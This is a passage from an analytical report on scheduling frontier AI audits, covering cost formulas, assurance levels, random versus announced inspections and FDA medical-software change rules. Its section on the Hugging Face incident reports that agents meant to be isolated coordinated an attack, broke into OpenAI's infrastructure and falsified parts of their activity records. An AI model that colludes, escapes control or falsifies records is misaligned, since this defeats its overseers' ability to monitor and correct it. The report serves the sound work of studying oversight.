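The table uses the formula d = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, where d is the chance of finding at least one failure, f is the share of work that would fail and n is the number of checks. The worked example used the same formula with f = 0.5. A 99% chance of finding a failure takes 17 checks a quarter if 25% of the work would fail, and 459 if 1% would.

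Seventeen checks can show that poor understanding is common, but they would probably miss a single piece of badly understood work. If a company produced 1,000 pieces in a quarter, the chance that 17 random checks would include that piece is 1.7%. Bodkin and colleagues therefore recommend that, when failures are rare, auditors choose what to examine using warning signs, such as automated measures suggesting that people barely reviewed the work. They also want some checks to remain random, so that results can show a trend.

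The table assumes that failures are independent and that auditors recognise every failure they examine. If auditors recognised only four in five, 17 checks would still give a 98% chance of finding a problem that affected a quarter of the work. Clustered failures are a bigger problem, because if they were all in one team and the auditors never sampled that team, they would find none. Spreading checks across the company reduces this risk. If staff learned to give convincing answers about work they did not understand, the checks could all miss the problem for the same reason.

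### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. Their cost estimates are loose guesses.

| Level | Typical length and access | What it can find | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, some internal information | Capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents | Capabilities that need skilled prompting; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
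| 2, moderate | Months; some model internals, safety documents, interviews across teams | Negligence; cherry-picked results; practice that departs from policy | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Compromised monitoring or hardware; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
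| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, "Frontier AI Auditing" recommended AI Assurance Level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It judged levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

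Moving up a level increases n and also allows an audit to find new kinds of fault. Four level 1 audits a year would cost $1.2 million to $2.4 million on these estimates, which might pay for a level 2 audit. All four would still rely largely on the developer's own account of how it follows its policies. If that account is false, the average time to discovery has no limit. But replacing the four with one yearly level 2 audit would let simpler faults last longer. It would often be better to run a deep audit at long intervals, with narrow ones in between.

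A narrow audit's findings can also be accurate for what it examined but wrong for the company as a whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For example, an audit might cover a well-protected public product but overlook a riskier model used inside the company, or it might test a model whose filters, tools or instructions differ from those that customers get. Safe components can also combine into an unsafe system, and a company with a secure public service can still poorly protect its model weights, the numbers that make up the model.

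### A six-day review of the Hugging Face incident

The outside review of the Hugging Face incident, an investigation after the event rather than a regular audit, shows how much depends on scope. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) answers seven agreed questions, mostly about the week from July 7 to July 13. Its scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat. Goyal and colleagues point out that the investigators could not query the main model involved and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR stated that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where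 its report noted otherwise.

Within those limits, the review found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The investigators worked from those messages and about 1,300 very long records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They used about $400,000 of free computing credits, as much as Brundage and colleagues estimate an entire level 1 audit would cost.

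Extra time changed the findings. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice, first to explain how it had assembled the data and later to supply a fuller set. The investigators learned only on the third visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in the agents' project, was the name of an agent directing much of the work. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that they did not understand the agents' complex organisation until their last day.

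In the worked example, the first unit of testing is the most productive. But if an auditor must spend its first days learning what the evidence means, those days are in effect part of the fixed cost, K. Suppose K is $1 million and the first two units of work find nothing because the auditor is still learning. The best audit then grows from three units every six months to five units every seven months. Six short reviews by six new teams would be much worse than one long review, because each team would have to learn the same things.

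The investigators' tools may also have shared a blind spot with the agents under investigation. The three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they analysed it with AI models similar to those in the incident. According to The Indian Express, METR's chief scientist found these models very credulous and often swayed by the agents' own reasoning. METR also estimated that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated. Repeating the same analysis would not reliably correct either problem.

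In the same article, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, says the break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing it. More visits under the same terms could not have settled either question. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of serious incidents to go further and establish what motives drove the agents and how training and deployment produced those motives.

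### Different intervals for different layers

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* divides what an audit covers into three layers, which go out of date at different speeds. The model layer covers dangerous capabilities and the safeguards trained into or attached to the model. The system layer covers the technical controls around the model, such as access to the weights, logging and incident response. The governance layer covers who can approve or stop a release and what the board is told.

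Findings about the model layer go out of date fastest. This can happen even if the developer changes nothing, because outsiders keep finding new ways to get round safeguards or draw out hidden abilities. System controls change more slowly, usually when engineers decide to change them. Decision rights and committees change least often, although a reorganisation or rapid hiring can disrupt them.

Model audits also cost the most and are the most likely to delay a release, because they need scarce specialists and secure access. Governance audits rely mainly on documents and interviews. The extra cost and delay of model audits narrow the gap between the best intervals for the two types. If model faults arose 16 times as often as governance faults and did the same harm, the square-root rule would make the interval between model audits a quarter of the interval between governance audits. If each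 model audit also cost four times as much as a governance audit, the model interval would be half the governance interval.

Internal auditors in other industries typically review high-risk areas every year, moderate-risk areas every 12 to 24 months and low-risk areas every 24 to 36 months. The Institute of Internal Auditors, their professional body, does not prescribe fixed intervals. For frontier AI, the internal-audit paper proposes a yearly baseline for governance and the more stable system controls, and half-yearly or quarterly reviews for models and the fastest-changing controls. It also suggests rapid reviews when something unexpected happens between scheduled audits. These give limited assurance within six to eight weeks.

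Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar division, with yearly or half-yearly reviews of governance and safety culture, extra reviews after events such as a new release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of settings that can change at any time.

Governance remains important even when its audits are far apart. One bad release decision can affect every model a company makes, so h may be large even where λ is small. An audit of one layer also cannot replace an audit of another. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had written policies and a register of its risks, but it had left known weaknesses in its software unrepaired. A check of the systems could have found those weaknesses even if a governance audit had found the paperwork in order. Similarly, a thorough test of a model does not show whether thieves could copy it.

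The auditor must also keep revising the list of high-risk areas. Professional standards require a new risk assessment at least once a year, and the accompanying guidance recommends reviewing the audit plan every quarter. In August 2025 Anthropic reported cyberattacks in which people were still closely directing its model. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out most of the operation. An audit plan written that summer and not revised for a year would have included too little testing for cyber risks.

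## Should audits come on announced dates or at random?

Audits of an honest developer only have to find faults. If the developer will break a rule whenever it benefits from doing so, audits must also deter breaches, meaning deliberate faults. For example, a company might skip tests it promised to run so that it can release a model sooner. Whether audits succeed depends partly on whether the developer knows when they are coming.

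### How often audits must happen to deter a breach

Suppose a breach gains the developer G in each month that it lasts and costs it P if an audit catches it. If the chance of an audit in any month is q, a breach of one month changes the developer's expected profit by G − qP. The breach does not pay if:

q ≥ G/P

If G is $5 million and P is $50 million (both invented for illustration), the chance of an audit must be at least 10% a month, or 1.2 audits a year on average. If an audit detects a breach with probability d, the rule becomes q ≥ G/(dP), so d = 0.5 raises the required chance to 20% a month.

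The rule does not depend on the cost of an audit, but total spending does. If each audit costs $2 million in total, a 10% monthly chance of an audit costs $2.4 million a year on average. Doubling the penalty to $100 million would halve that. Varas and colleagues point out that unlimited fines would make the problem trivial, because even a tiny chance of an audit would deter any breach.

Suppose the law caps the penalty at $1 million. The required chance is then 500%, which is impossible. Even with a perfect audit every month, the developer would pay $1 million each time and keep $4 million. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational Enforcement*, have to rule out the same situation in their model of a regulator and a firm. If the firm's maximum loss is too small, it makes no effort to comply even when the regulator sees everything all the time.

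Something other than the fine must then deter the breach. If a failed audit also causes a release delay that costs the developer $49 million, the total penalty is back to $50 million and a 10% chance is enough again. Lost customers or a damaged reputation could have the same effect.

Employers face a similar problem when they cannot pay large bonuses. Cetemen, Kim and colleagues (2026) find in *Midterm Review* that a review partway through a job can sustain effort in this case when a final bonus alone cannot, because the employer can make the rest of the job depend on the result. A very early review reveals almost nothing, and a very late one leaves little work to offer or withhold. By the same reasoning, auditing a model just before its developer retires it is a weak deterrent if the main penalty is losing permission to deploy that model.

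The developer also loses if its breach causes an accident, but that risk is a weak deterrent when accidents are rare. Fallah and Jordan (2023), in *Contract Design With Safety Inspections*, study a firm that receives a share of a project's value unless its neglect of safety causes harm or an inspector discovers the neglect, in which case it receives nothing. Suppose safety measures cost $1 million and the project is worth $100 million. If neglect causes harm less than 1% of the time, the firm will neglect safety unless someone inspects it, even if its share is the whole $100 million.

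### Does the evidence last until the audit?

If a perfect audit takes place every December and a breach leaves no evidence once it stops, a developer facing the $50 million penalty can follow the rule in December and break it in the other eleven months. It gains $55 million a year and never pays a penalty. Random audits with a 10% chance each month would deter it all year and require an average of 1.2 audits a year instead of one.

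If the evidence is permanent, the December audit finds any breach since the previous audit. Breaching for all twelve months still gains $60 million, which is more than the penalty, so a year between audits is slightly too long. Ten months is just short enough. A 10% chance of an audit each month gives the same average frequency, so random dates save nothing.

Models of inspection disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about what might happen between a breach and the next audit, such as the evidence fading or an accident occurring. They also differ on whether the inspector values information for its own sake and whether anyone can trust it to carry out its plan. In the models of Varas and colleagues, of Wagner and Knoepfle, and of breakthroughs and breakdowns, each inspection costs the inspector a lump sum, like K.

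### Information or incentives

In the model by Varas and colleagues, evidence from an inspection gradually goes out of date. A firm's product has either high or low quality. The quality is redrawn at random times, on average v times a year, and the firm's effort raises the chance that it will be high. Customers cannot see the quality, so the firm's income depends on its reputation, which is the public's estimate of the chance that quality is high. The regulator publishes what each inspection finds but imposes no fines.

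Effort made today benefits the firm only if its effect lasts until the next inspection. An inspection t years away therefore has weight e^(−(r + v)t), where r is the firm's yearly discount rate. The firm will keep making full effort only if the expected weight of the next inspection is always at least k(r + v)/v, where k is the cost of effort relative to the income from a perfect reputation.

One of the paper's illustrations uses r = 0.1, v = 1 and k = 0.2, which makes the required weight 0.22. With fixed dates, the firm has the least incentive to make an effort on the day after an inspection. To motivate it even then, inspections must be at most 1.4 years apart, and the incentive is stronger than necessary as the next date approaches. Random inspections at a constant rate provide the same incentive every day, and they need to happen only once every 3.2 years on average. Random dates are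 therefore best if the regulator cares only about incentives.

Random dates are a poor way to gather information, though. They can put an inspection soon after the last one, when it reveals little because quality has probably not changed. A regulator that values information for its own sake prefers to wait until it is more uncertain about quality before inspecting.

When the regulator wants both information and incentives, the best policy depends on the cost of an inspection. If inspections are cheap, the regulator will want frequent information anyway, and frequent inspections on fixed dates provide enough incentive. If inspections are expensive, it can afford few more than incentives require, so it should choose random dates, which provide more incentive per inspection. At intermediate costs, the best policy starts with a quiet period after each inspection. The regulator inspects some of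 the firms on the day the quiet period ends and the rest at random times after that. A high fixed cost K is therefore a reason for random dates as well as for longer intervals.

Varas and colleagues expect moderate fines to favour fixed dates over random ones. The fines already give the firm more reason to behave, so the regulator can time audits for the information they provide.

Some evidence from practice suggests that random inspections reduce harm. Varas and colleagues cite a natural experiment in which companies subject to random US workplace-safety inspections had 9.4% fewer injuries than uninspected companies. Because the comparison was with no inspections, it cannot show whether inspections on announced dates would have worked as well.

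### Breakthroughs and breakdowns

The best timing also depends on whether poor work is likely to end a project before the inspector arrives. Cetemen and colleagues note recent research on a model in which a project ends after a breakthrough, a breakdown or a failed inspection. Each inspection reveals any past shirking. In this model, fixed dates are best when effort mainly brings breakthroughs, and random dates are best when it mainly prevents breakdowns.

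To see why, suppose that a security team that neglects its work has a 50% chance each year of causing a disaster. An audit fixed for a year from now has only a 50% chance of happening before the disaster, which weakens its deterrent effect. Random audits that are 17 months apart on average have the same 50% chance of coming first, and that chance stays the same every day. They therefore match the deterrence that annual audits provide right after each audit, with about 30% fewer audits.

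Now suppose that a hard-working researcher has a 50% chance each year of making the discovery that ends the project, while an idle one will never make it. A review fixed for a year from now will always catch the idle researcher, and half the time the hard-working one will have finished before then, so the employer won't have to pay for the review. If the review date is random, with the same average wait, the employer has to pay to review the hard-working researcher 59% of the time instead of 50%. The fixed date is cheaper here because shirking delays the end of the project instead of bringing it forward.

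Fixed and random dates cost the same if evidence is permanent and effort doesn't change the chance of either a breakthrough or a breakdown, as in the ten-month example.

If shirking only sometimes leaves evidence, a second inspection soon after the first is unlikely to find anything new, which is another reason to space audits out. Fixed dates can then be best even for preventing breakdowns, as long as effort does not affect the risk of one too strongly. If it does, the best policy is a quiet period followed by random inspections, as in the intermediate policy of Varas and colleagues, although here the inspector puts no value on information for its own sake. Random dates become more attractive if good behaviour quickly erases the evidence, because the developer can then clean up just before an announced audit.

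### Will the auditor carry out a random plan?

Wagner and Knoepfle begin with Boeing's 737 MAX. To save money, the US aviation regulator had increasingly let manufacturers certify their own aircraft, and by 2018 Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own work. Two crashes then killed 346 people, and a congressional investigation blamed "grossly insufficient oversight" by the regulator.

In their model, a firm moves in and out of compliance at random moments, and effort makes compliance more likely. The firm reports its own status. While it reports a breach, it pays a steady fine and the regulator does not inspect it. While it reports compliance, the regulator inspects it from time to time, and a false report brings the maximum penalty.

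The regulator can always be tempted to skip an inspection, because if the threat of inspection works, the firm is complying and the inspection costs money but finds nothing. When the date is fixed, the regulator has a reason to turn up: the firm would notice a missed inspection, conclude that the regulator had stopped checking, and stop making an effort. When dates are random, nobody can tell a skipped inspection from one that was never due. Wagner and Knoepfle show that a regulator that cannot commit to a plan gains nothing from random dates and does best with a fixed cycle.

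If the regulator can commit to a plan, random inspections are cheaper than inspections on fixed dates. Self-reporting adds to this advantage, so it does not explain why fixed dates are ever better. A firm that knows the next date may hide a breach and hope to fix it in time. To prevent this, the regulator has to fine reported breaches more heavily as the inspection approaches. Because the firm expects these fines, it has less to lose if the regulator catches it lying.

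Random inspections can save a lot of money. Suppose full effort costs a developer $1 million a year, its compliance can change about once a year, and full effort gives it a 90% chance of being compliant after each change. It discounts the future at 10% a year and can lose at most $30 million. Wagner and Knoepfle's formulas then require an inspection every 2.4 years if the dates are fixed, but only every 14.5 years on average if they are random. The fixed plan costs nearly five times as much. The random rate follows from the same G/P rule as before. Hiding a breach saves $1.2 million a year in fines and puts about $17.8 million at risk, so a 7% chance of inspection each year is enough to deter it. These long intervals assume perfect inspections and don't account for honest faults.

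One way to make a random plan credible is to have one body choose the dates and another carry out the inspections. In Germany, the European Central Bank or the national supervisor, BaFin, schedules bank audits and the Bundesbank conducts them, so the body that decides on an audit does not bear its cost. Another way is to inspect a constant share of many firms and publish the results. The US Environmental Protection Agency's public database listed more than 44,000 facilities inspected in the year to April 2021. Anyone would notice a sharp drop in that number, but no single facility can predict when it will be inspected.

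Wagner and Knoepfle warn that this is much harder in an industry with a few large companies, which describes frontier AI. An auditor could instead apply the idea inside each company by promising 20 checks a quarter, choosing at random which teams or systems to check, and publishing the number it completed. It could also draw a year's dates in advance, leave a sealed list with a third party, and let everyone compare the list with its visits at the end of the year.

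An inspector may also keep monitoring in order to learn. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026), in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, model an inspector that pays a running cost for monitoring instead of a lump sum per visit. The level of risk changes over time, and the inspector learns about it only by monitoring. An inspector that values this knowledge monitors more than the immediate benefit would justify, and people offend less because they expect this. The extra deterrence disappears if potential offenders see the same data as the inspector. This seriously limits how far the result applies to AI audits, because a developer usually sees the findings about itself.

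### When auditors cannot cover everyone

Suppose three developers must each face a 10% monthly chance of an audit to be deterred from breaking the rules, but the auditors can provide only 20% in total. If the auditors divide their time equally, each developer faces a 6.7% chance and none is deterred. If they instead give two developers a 10% chance each, they deter those two but not the third.

Solan and Zhao (2021), in *Dynamic monitoring under resource constraints*, look for the plan that minimises the rate of violations over time when the inspector can commit to it. In the best plan, firms first compete in a kind of tournament, which the firm that is monitored more often wins. The prize is lighter monitoring, and the winner then violates the rules more in the long run. Some sectors already use lighter inspection as a reward. Varas and colleagues cite British schools, where inspectors visited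 outstanding schools every five years and inadequate ones every two years.

Allocating frontier AI audits to minimise the number of violations would be dangerous, because it treats all violations alike when one stolen model could do more harm than a hundred missing documents. A developer with a good record may also have the most capable models, so if auditors must leave someone out, they should consider possible harm as well as past behaviour.

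A firm can also benefit from making itself expensive to inspect. Fallah and Jordan consider firms that differ only in how much they cost to inspect. The regulator may spend its whole budget on the cheap ones and never inspect many of the others. An AI developer has some control over the fixed cost K, because it negotiates the contract and sets up the auditor's access. Standard access terms would remove much of that control, and charging the developer for any extra cost would remove much of the benefit of raising K.

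### Announced and surprise audits of AI

Random audit dates seem better suited to most AI safety work, which resembles maintenance in that its purpose is to keep safeguards running, prevent thefts and stop models from causing accidents. A serious failure could also happen before a distant audit, which again favours surprise. The choice arises mainly for periodic audits, because a release audit cannot surprise a developer who chooses when to submit the model.

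Random dates also delay the discovery of honest faults. If audits come at a constant random rate, T years apart on average, the average time from a new fault to the next audit is T years, instead of T/2 on a fixed schedule. In the earlier worked example, the best fixed schedule is an audit every six months and costs $8 million a year. The best random schedule has an average interval of 4.2 months and costs $11.3 million a year. In this model, the best random schedule costs 41% more than the best fixed one, whatever the values of K, λ and h.

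An auditor can reduce this extra cost by choosing one random day in each fixed period. With the best period length, the total cost is $8.6 million, only 8% more than with fixed dates. But after an audit early in a period, the developer knows it will not be audited again until the next period begins.

Large audits also need notice, because they take time to set up and the scarce specialists who do them cannot stay on call for a random date. US workplace-safety law generally bans advance notice of inspections but, for the same reason, makes an exception for those that need special preparation.

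Notice does harm only if it gives the developer time to hide a breach. Two weeks' notice matters little if the breach would take three months to put right. These are rough judgements about common subjects of an audit:

| What the auditor checks | Time a developer would need to put it right | Notice the auditor needs | Better timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a deployed model can do | Weeks or months | Weeks | Announced |
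| Past training runs and release decisions | Not possible if the records are tamper-evident | Days | Announced |
| Whether filters and monitoring are switched on | Minutes or hours | Almost none, with standing access | Unannounced |
| Whether staff follow access and approval rules | Hours or days | Almost none, with standing access | Unannounced |

The table suggests combining large scheduled audits with small unannounced checks. If an unannounced check costs $50,000 and has a 50% chance of finding a breach that gains $5 million a month, and the penalty is $50 million, a 20% chance of a check each month is enough to deter the breach. That averages 2.4 checks a year, which cost $120,000. Adding them to the six-monthly audits in the worked example raises the yearly total from $8 million to $8.12 million, compared with $11.3 million if the large audits themselves came at random.

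The checks are this cheap only if the auditor already has accounts, equipment and permission to enter. METR's employees at Anthropic have much of this, so they might be able to check whether a safeguard is running without asking anyone to prepare. An auditor that has to request access for each check would reveal the timing and pay much of K again. The dates also have to stay secret. Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulated repeated compliance audits in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* and found that a randomised schedule helps when the auditor keeps the dates private.

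Where surprise visits are impractical, the auditor can announce the date but not the subject. Suppose it visits every quarter and examines three of ten areas, chosen at random on the day. Each area then has a 30% chance of examination per visit, and the developer has to prepare all ten. This works well against breaches that leave lasting evidence or take a long time to fix, but does little against a breach that the developer can suspend during the visit.

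Small checks deter only breaches within their scope, so the auditor needs to vary what it checks and use the scheduled audits to look for breaches the small checks would miss. A developer that takes part voluntarily can also refuse unannounced visits or end the audits after a bad result. The threat of a surprise check is then limited by how much the developer would be harmed by being seen to refuse it.

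## What happens when the developer decides when to submit?

The developer chooses the date of a release audit, because the auditor has nothing to examine until the developer submits something. Someone else can choose the date of a periodic audit. Each submission costs the developer K, which here covers fees, staff time and any loss from delaying the release. Combining several changes into one submission saves money, but finished improvements earn nothing while they wait.

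Suppose each year's work adds a dollars a year of value once customers have it. If releases are T years apart, the improvements waiting at any moment would be worth aT/2 a year on average. The developer's cost is:

yearly cost = K/T + aT/2

This is lowest when:

T = √(2K/a)

The rule has the same form as the one for periodic audits, with delayed value in place of damage from undetected faults. If K is $3 million and a is $24 million (both invented for illustration), the best interval is √(6/24) = 0.5 years, or six months. Submissions and waiting then each cost $6 million a year. If K fell to $0.75 million, the best interval would be three months and the total cost would halve to $6 million a year.

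K should include only the delay costs that each additional submission adds. Suppose every audit takes a month and the engineers spend that month working on the next version. Every improvement then reaches customers a month late, which costs $2 million a year whether the developer submits twice a year or ten times. That is a good reason to speed up audits, but it gives the developer no reason to combine changes into fewer submissions. A submission does add a delay cost if engineers must stop work while the auditor tests a frozen model, or if the company misses a launch date.

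### The public's best interval

The developer's a leaves out a release's effects on everyone else. If each year's work includes safety fixes that prevent $72 million a year of harm to other people, the work is worth $96 million a year to the public, and the public's best interval is three months instead of six. If instead the new capabilities cause $18 million a year of harm even after the model passes an audit, the work is worth only $6 million a year to the public, and the best interval is a year. If they cause more than $24 million a year of harm, the public is better off without the release, whatever the interval.

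The public's K can also differ from the developer's. If a charity or a government spends another $9 million on each audit, the full fixed cost is $12 million and the best interval is again a year, but the developer still submits every six months because it pays only $3 million.

A regulator can't tell from the number of submissions alone whether a developer submits too rarely or too often. Safety fixes should usually come out sooner than the developer would choose, and risky new capabilities later.

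### What saving up changes does to safety

Suppose engineers finish a fix for a fault that does $32 million of harm a year, halfway between two six-monthly submissions. If the fix waits for the next submission, the fault does another $8 million of harm. An extra submission now would cost $3 million but release other finished work three months early, which is worth $1.5 million, so its net cost would be $1.5 million. If the developer bears only a tenth of the harm, submitting early saves it just $0.8 million, so it holds the fix until the next scheduled submission.

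Larger bundles are also harder to examine. Five changes form ten pairs that can interact, and ten changes form 45. When a test result gets worse, the auditor has to work out which change caused it, and a large improvement from one change can hide a small decline from another.

A good auditor gives the developer a reason to keep bundles small. If a single fault is enough to fail the whole submission, one bad update can hold up nineteen good ones. In the earlier example, where one update in twenty introduces a fault, a bundle of five updates has a 77% chance of containing no faults, and a bundle of twenty has only a 36% chance.

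The developer can also avoid K by describing a change as too small to need review. Crabtree, McGarry and Urquhart (2024), in *AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk*, interviewed five people who deal with AI risk at work, including staff at a medical device company. The company's research director said that the regulatory department always asks whether a change alters what the device is for. If it does, and the regulator wants a clinical trial, the new filing can take up to a year and a half. That delay gives the company a strong reason to answer no.

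The rule for deterring breaches also applies when a developer claims that a change is too minor to audit. If the claim saves $3 million and the penalty for making it wrongly is $50 million, someone must check at least 6% of such claims. Without those checks, a high fixed cost per audit (K) encourages developers to combine changes that clearly need an audit and split up those that might avoid one.

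### When submitting is cheap

A low K creates the opposite problem. Suppose an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing one audit. If the developer can submit it ten times and the results are independent, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

The developer will keep resubmitting the model as long as a 5% chance of passing is worth more than K, the fixed cost of each audit. Passing must therefore be worth more than $60 million to the developer if K is $3 million, but only more than $1 million if K is $50,000. A fixed cost deters some resubmissions, but a leading model could easily be worth more than $60 million to its developer.

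Independent results make repeated periodic audits more likely to catch a fault, but when the developer can keep resubmitting, they make a faulty model more likely to pass eventually. If the same tests give the same answer every time, the chance that a faulty model passes stays at 5% even after ten attempts. It rises towards 40% if the results vary by chance or the developer can switch auditors. It can rise above 40% if the developer learns from each failure how to pass the test without removing the fault, which also makes the test material less useful for later audits.

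The auditor could make each audit stricter. To keep an unsafe model's chance of passing at least once in ten attempts at 5%, each audit could pass only about one unsafe model in 200. That takes eight units of testing instead of five on the earlier detection curve, where each unit catches half of the remaining faults.

### Gradual decline in medical software

The closest worked-out case is medical software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has traditionally approved "locked" algorithms, which do not change after approval, and reviewed later versions separately. In 2019 it proposed letting companies make some changes under a procedure it had approved in advance. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated several possible forms of this procedure.

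The worry was bio-creep, a problem already known from drug trials. If each new drug may be slightly worse than the latest one, a series of approvals can end with a drug much worse than the first.

The simulated software sorts patients into sick and healthy, and it is scored on the share of sick patients it identifies and the share of healthy patients it clears. A new version is acceptable if neither score is more than 0.05 lower and at least one is higher. In one simulation, every proposed version was 0.025 worse than the current one on one score and 0.0125 better on the other, and the score that got worse alternated. Each change was acceptable by itself, but every two changes lowered both scores by 0.0125. In another simulation, every proposed version was 0.04 better on both scores.

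| Approval rule | Final score when proposals get worse | Average score over time when proposals get better |
|---|---|---|
| Approve no changes | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Approve every change | Falls until the software is useless | 0.79 |
| Compare with the original version | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Limit the number of bad approvals | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Limit bad approvals relative to proven improvements | 0.78 | 0.76 |

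Comparing each version only with the latest one let scores fall from 0.79 to 0.72. Comparing with the original prevented this but failed in a third simulation, where proposals first improved and then alternately declined and improved. Versions worse than the current one could still beat the original, so the final score was 0.75, compared with 0.80 under the last two rules.

Those two rules control errors across the whole series of tests. Both require a new version to be acceptable compared with every version approved before it. The first rule allows at most 0.2 bad approvals on average in any 15 rounds. Each test uses up some of this allowance, and the developer gets it back once the test is more than 15 rounds old. Under the second rule, the developer also gains allowance whenever a version proves clearly better than earlier ones. Ordinary approvals don't add to the allowance, because a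 developer could otherwise build it up by switching back and forth between two nearly equal versions.

Error control slows improvement. When every proposal was better than the last, all the rules that allowed changes ended at a score of about 0.80, but some took longer to get there. Approving everything raised the average score over time by 0.108, compared with never updating. Comparing with the latest version raised it by 0.088, and the two error-controlled rules raised it by 0.071 and 0.075, about two-thirds of the benefit of approving everything. In a simulation where the developer retrained the same model on a growing set of data, the error-controlled rules kept about 70% of that benefit. Feng and colleagues describe the loss as not substantial, but it could matter to a patient whose illness the older version misses.

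Error control also cannot continue forever if the developer never gets any allowance back, because the tests would become so strict that almost nothing could pass. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could instead do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

Their rules also depend on stable conditions. In a simulation where the better of two versions kept changing, poor versions sometimes looked good when tested. The first error-controlled rule ended with a score of 0.63, compared with 0.77 for software that never changed.

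### Changes approved in advance

The FDA now lets a company submit a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device, then make the changes described in the plan without another submission. According to *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, the plan has to describe the changes, set out how the company will test them and what results count as a pass, and assess their benefits and risks. The FDA finalised its guidance in December 2024 and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

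González, Fuchs and colleagues (2024) explain in *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* that a plan can cover retraining, a new model design or support for new scanners. A new intended use or a change that brings new risks still needs a full review.

Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, received an update under such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the conditions. The new version had to meet the original device's accuracy targets on test data from patients who were not in the training data. The company also had to show that the new version was not worse than the previous one for particular groups of patients. The original targets limit how far accuracy can fall over successive updates, which a comparison with only the latest version would not do.

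A plan replaces many payments of K with one larger payment at the start. If testing a change covered by the plan then costs the developer only $30,000, the best interval in the first example falls from six months to 18 days.

Few AI devices have plans so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports them in 28 of the 168 authorised in 2024, or 17%.

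Crabtree and colleagues doubt that plans can stop a series of small permitted changes from adding up to a substantial one, which is another case of bio-creep. A company can also list only the changes it foresees, and *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an article on proposals to introduce the same mechanism in European device law, points out that makers of innovative AI often cannot foresee them.

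### How often companies update AI devices

*Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) traced 416 AI devices through 567 FDA approvals up to July 2023, mostly before plans of this kind were available. Companies had updated 101 of the devices, a median of 17 months after the previous approval. Only six updates involved retraining on new data. The most common update, made to 55 devices, added a new task, such as finding fractures in the ankle as well as the wrist. The data come from approvals, so they miss changes that companies made without a new filing.

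A high fixed cost per audit (K) is probably one reason the intervals are long. González and colleagues describe approval in Europe as slow and extremely expensive, and say small companies may therefore wait longer than necessary to release an update. In July 2023, only seven of the 35 European approval bodies that one firm tracked offered an audit within a year.

But K cannot explain why companies added many features and did little retraining, since both kinds of change needed approval. Wu and colleagues suspect that new features help sales more. In the notation used here, the company's a is low for retraining, however much patients would gain from it. Lower audit costs would then bring more updates, but not necessarily the ones that matter most for safety.

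Retraining can also make a model worse. Wu and colleagues trained models to spot collapsed lungs in X-rays from one of three hospitals, then retrained them on data from another. Retraining raised the chance of ranking a random sick patient above a random healthy one by 7.5 percentage points on average at the new hospital, but lowered it by 17.6 points at the original one. An auditor who tested the retrained models only at the new hospital would have missed the decline and approved them.

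### What carries over to general-purpose models

Comparing each version only with the last one is risky for AI models too, because a dangerous capability can grow through a series of small updates. Suppose a developer must submit a model for audit only if its score on a hacking test is more than five points above the previous version's. Ten updates that each add four points would raise the score by 40 points without an audit.

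The error-controlled rules are harder to transfer. A medical device has one stated purpose and a few agreed measures of success, and doctors eventually learn which patients were sick. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, many of which its developer never thought of, and nobody collects correct answers for most of them. If an auditor tracked 100 measures and each had an independent 1% chance of showing a false decline, a harmless update would pass all of them only 37% of the time. With fewer measures, the auditor might miss a real decline elsewhere, like the one at the original hospital.

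A device that detects more disease is a better device, but an AI model that writes better software may also be better at breaking into software. So an auditor of AI models can't treat a higher score as proof that a change is acceptable.

Medical regulators are starting to face similar difficulties. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) reports that an FDA discussion paper on generative AI devices suggests retesting modified devices against benchmarks. When a device writes free text, another AI model often has to grade the answers. The FDA's guidance on change plans sets no accuracy standard for these graders, so an apparent improvement in the device might come from a flaw in the grader.

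Plans approved in advance could still work for the parts of an AI system whose changes are easy to specify. A developer could list how it will update a filter, block a newly discovered attack or replace a server, along with the tests each change must pass. It could not do the same for a new training run, since it often does not know what the resulting model will be able to do.

### Approval before release or review afterwards

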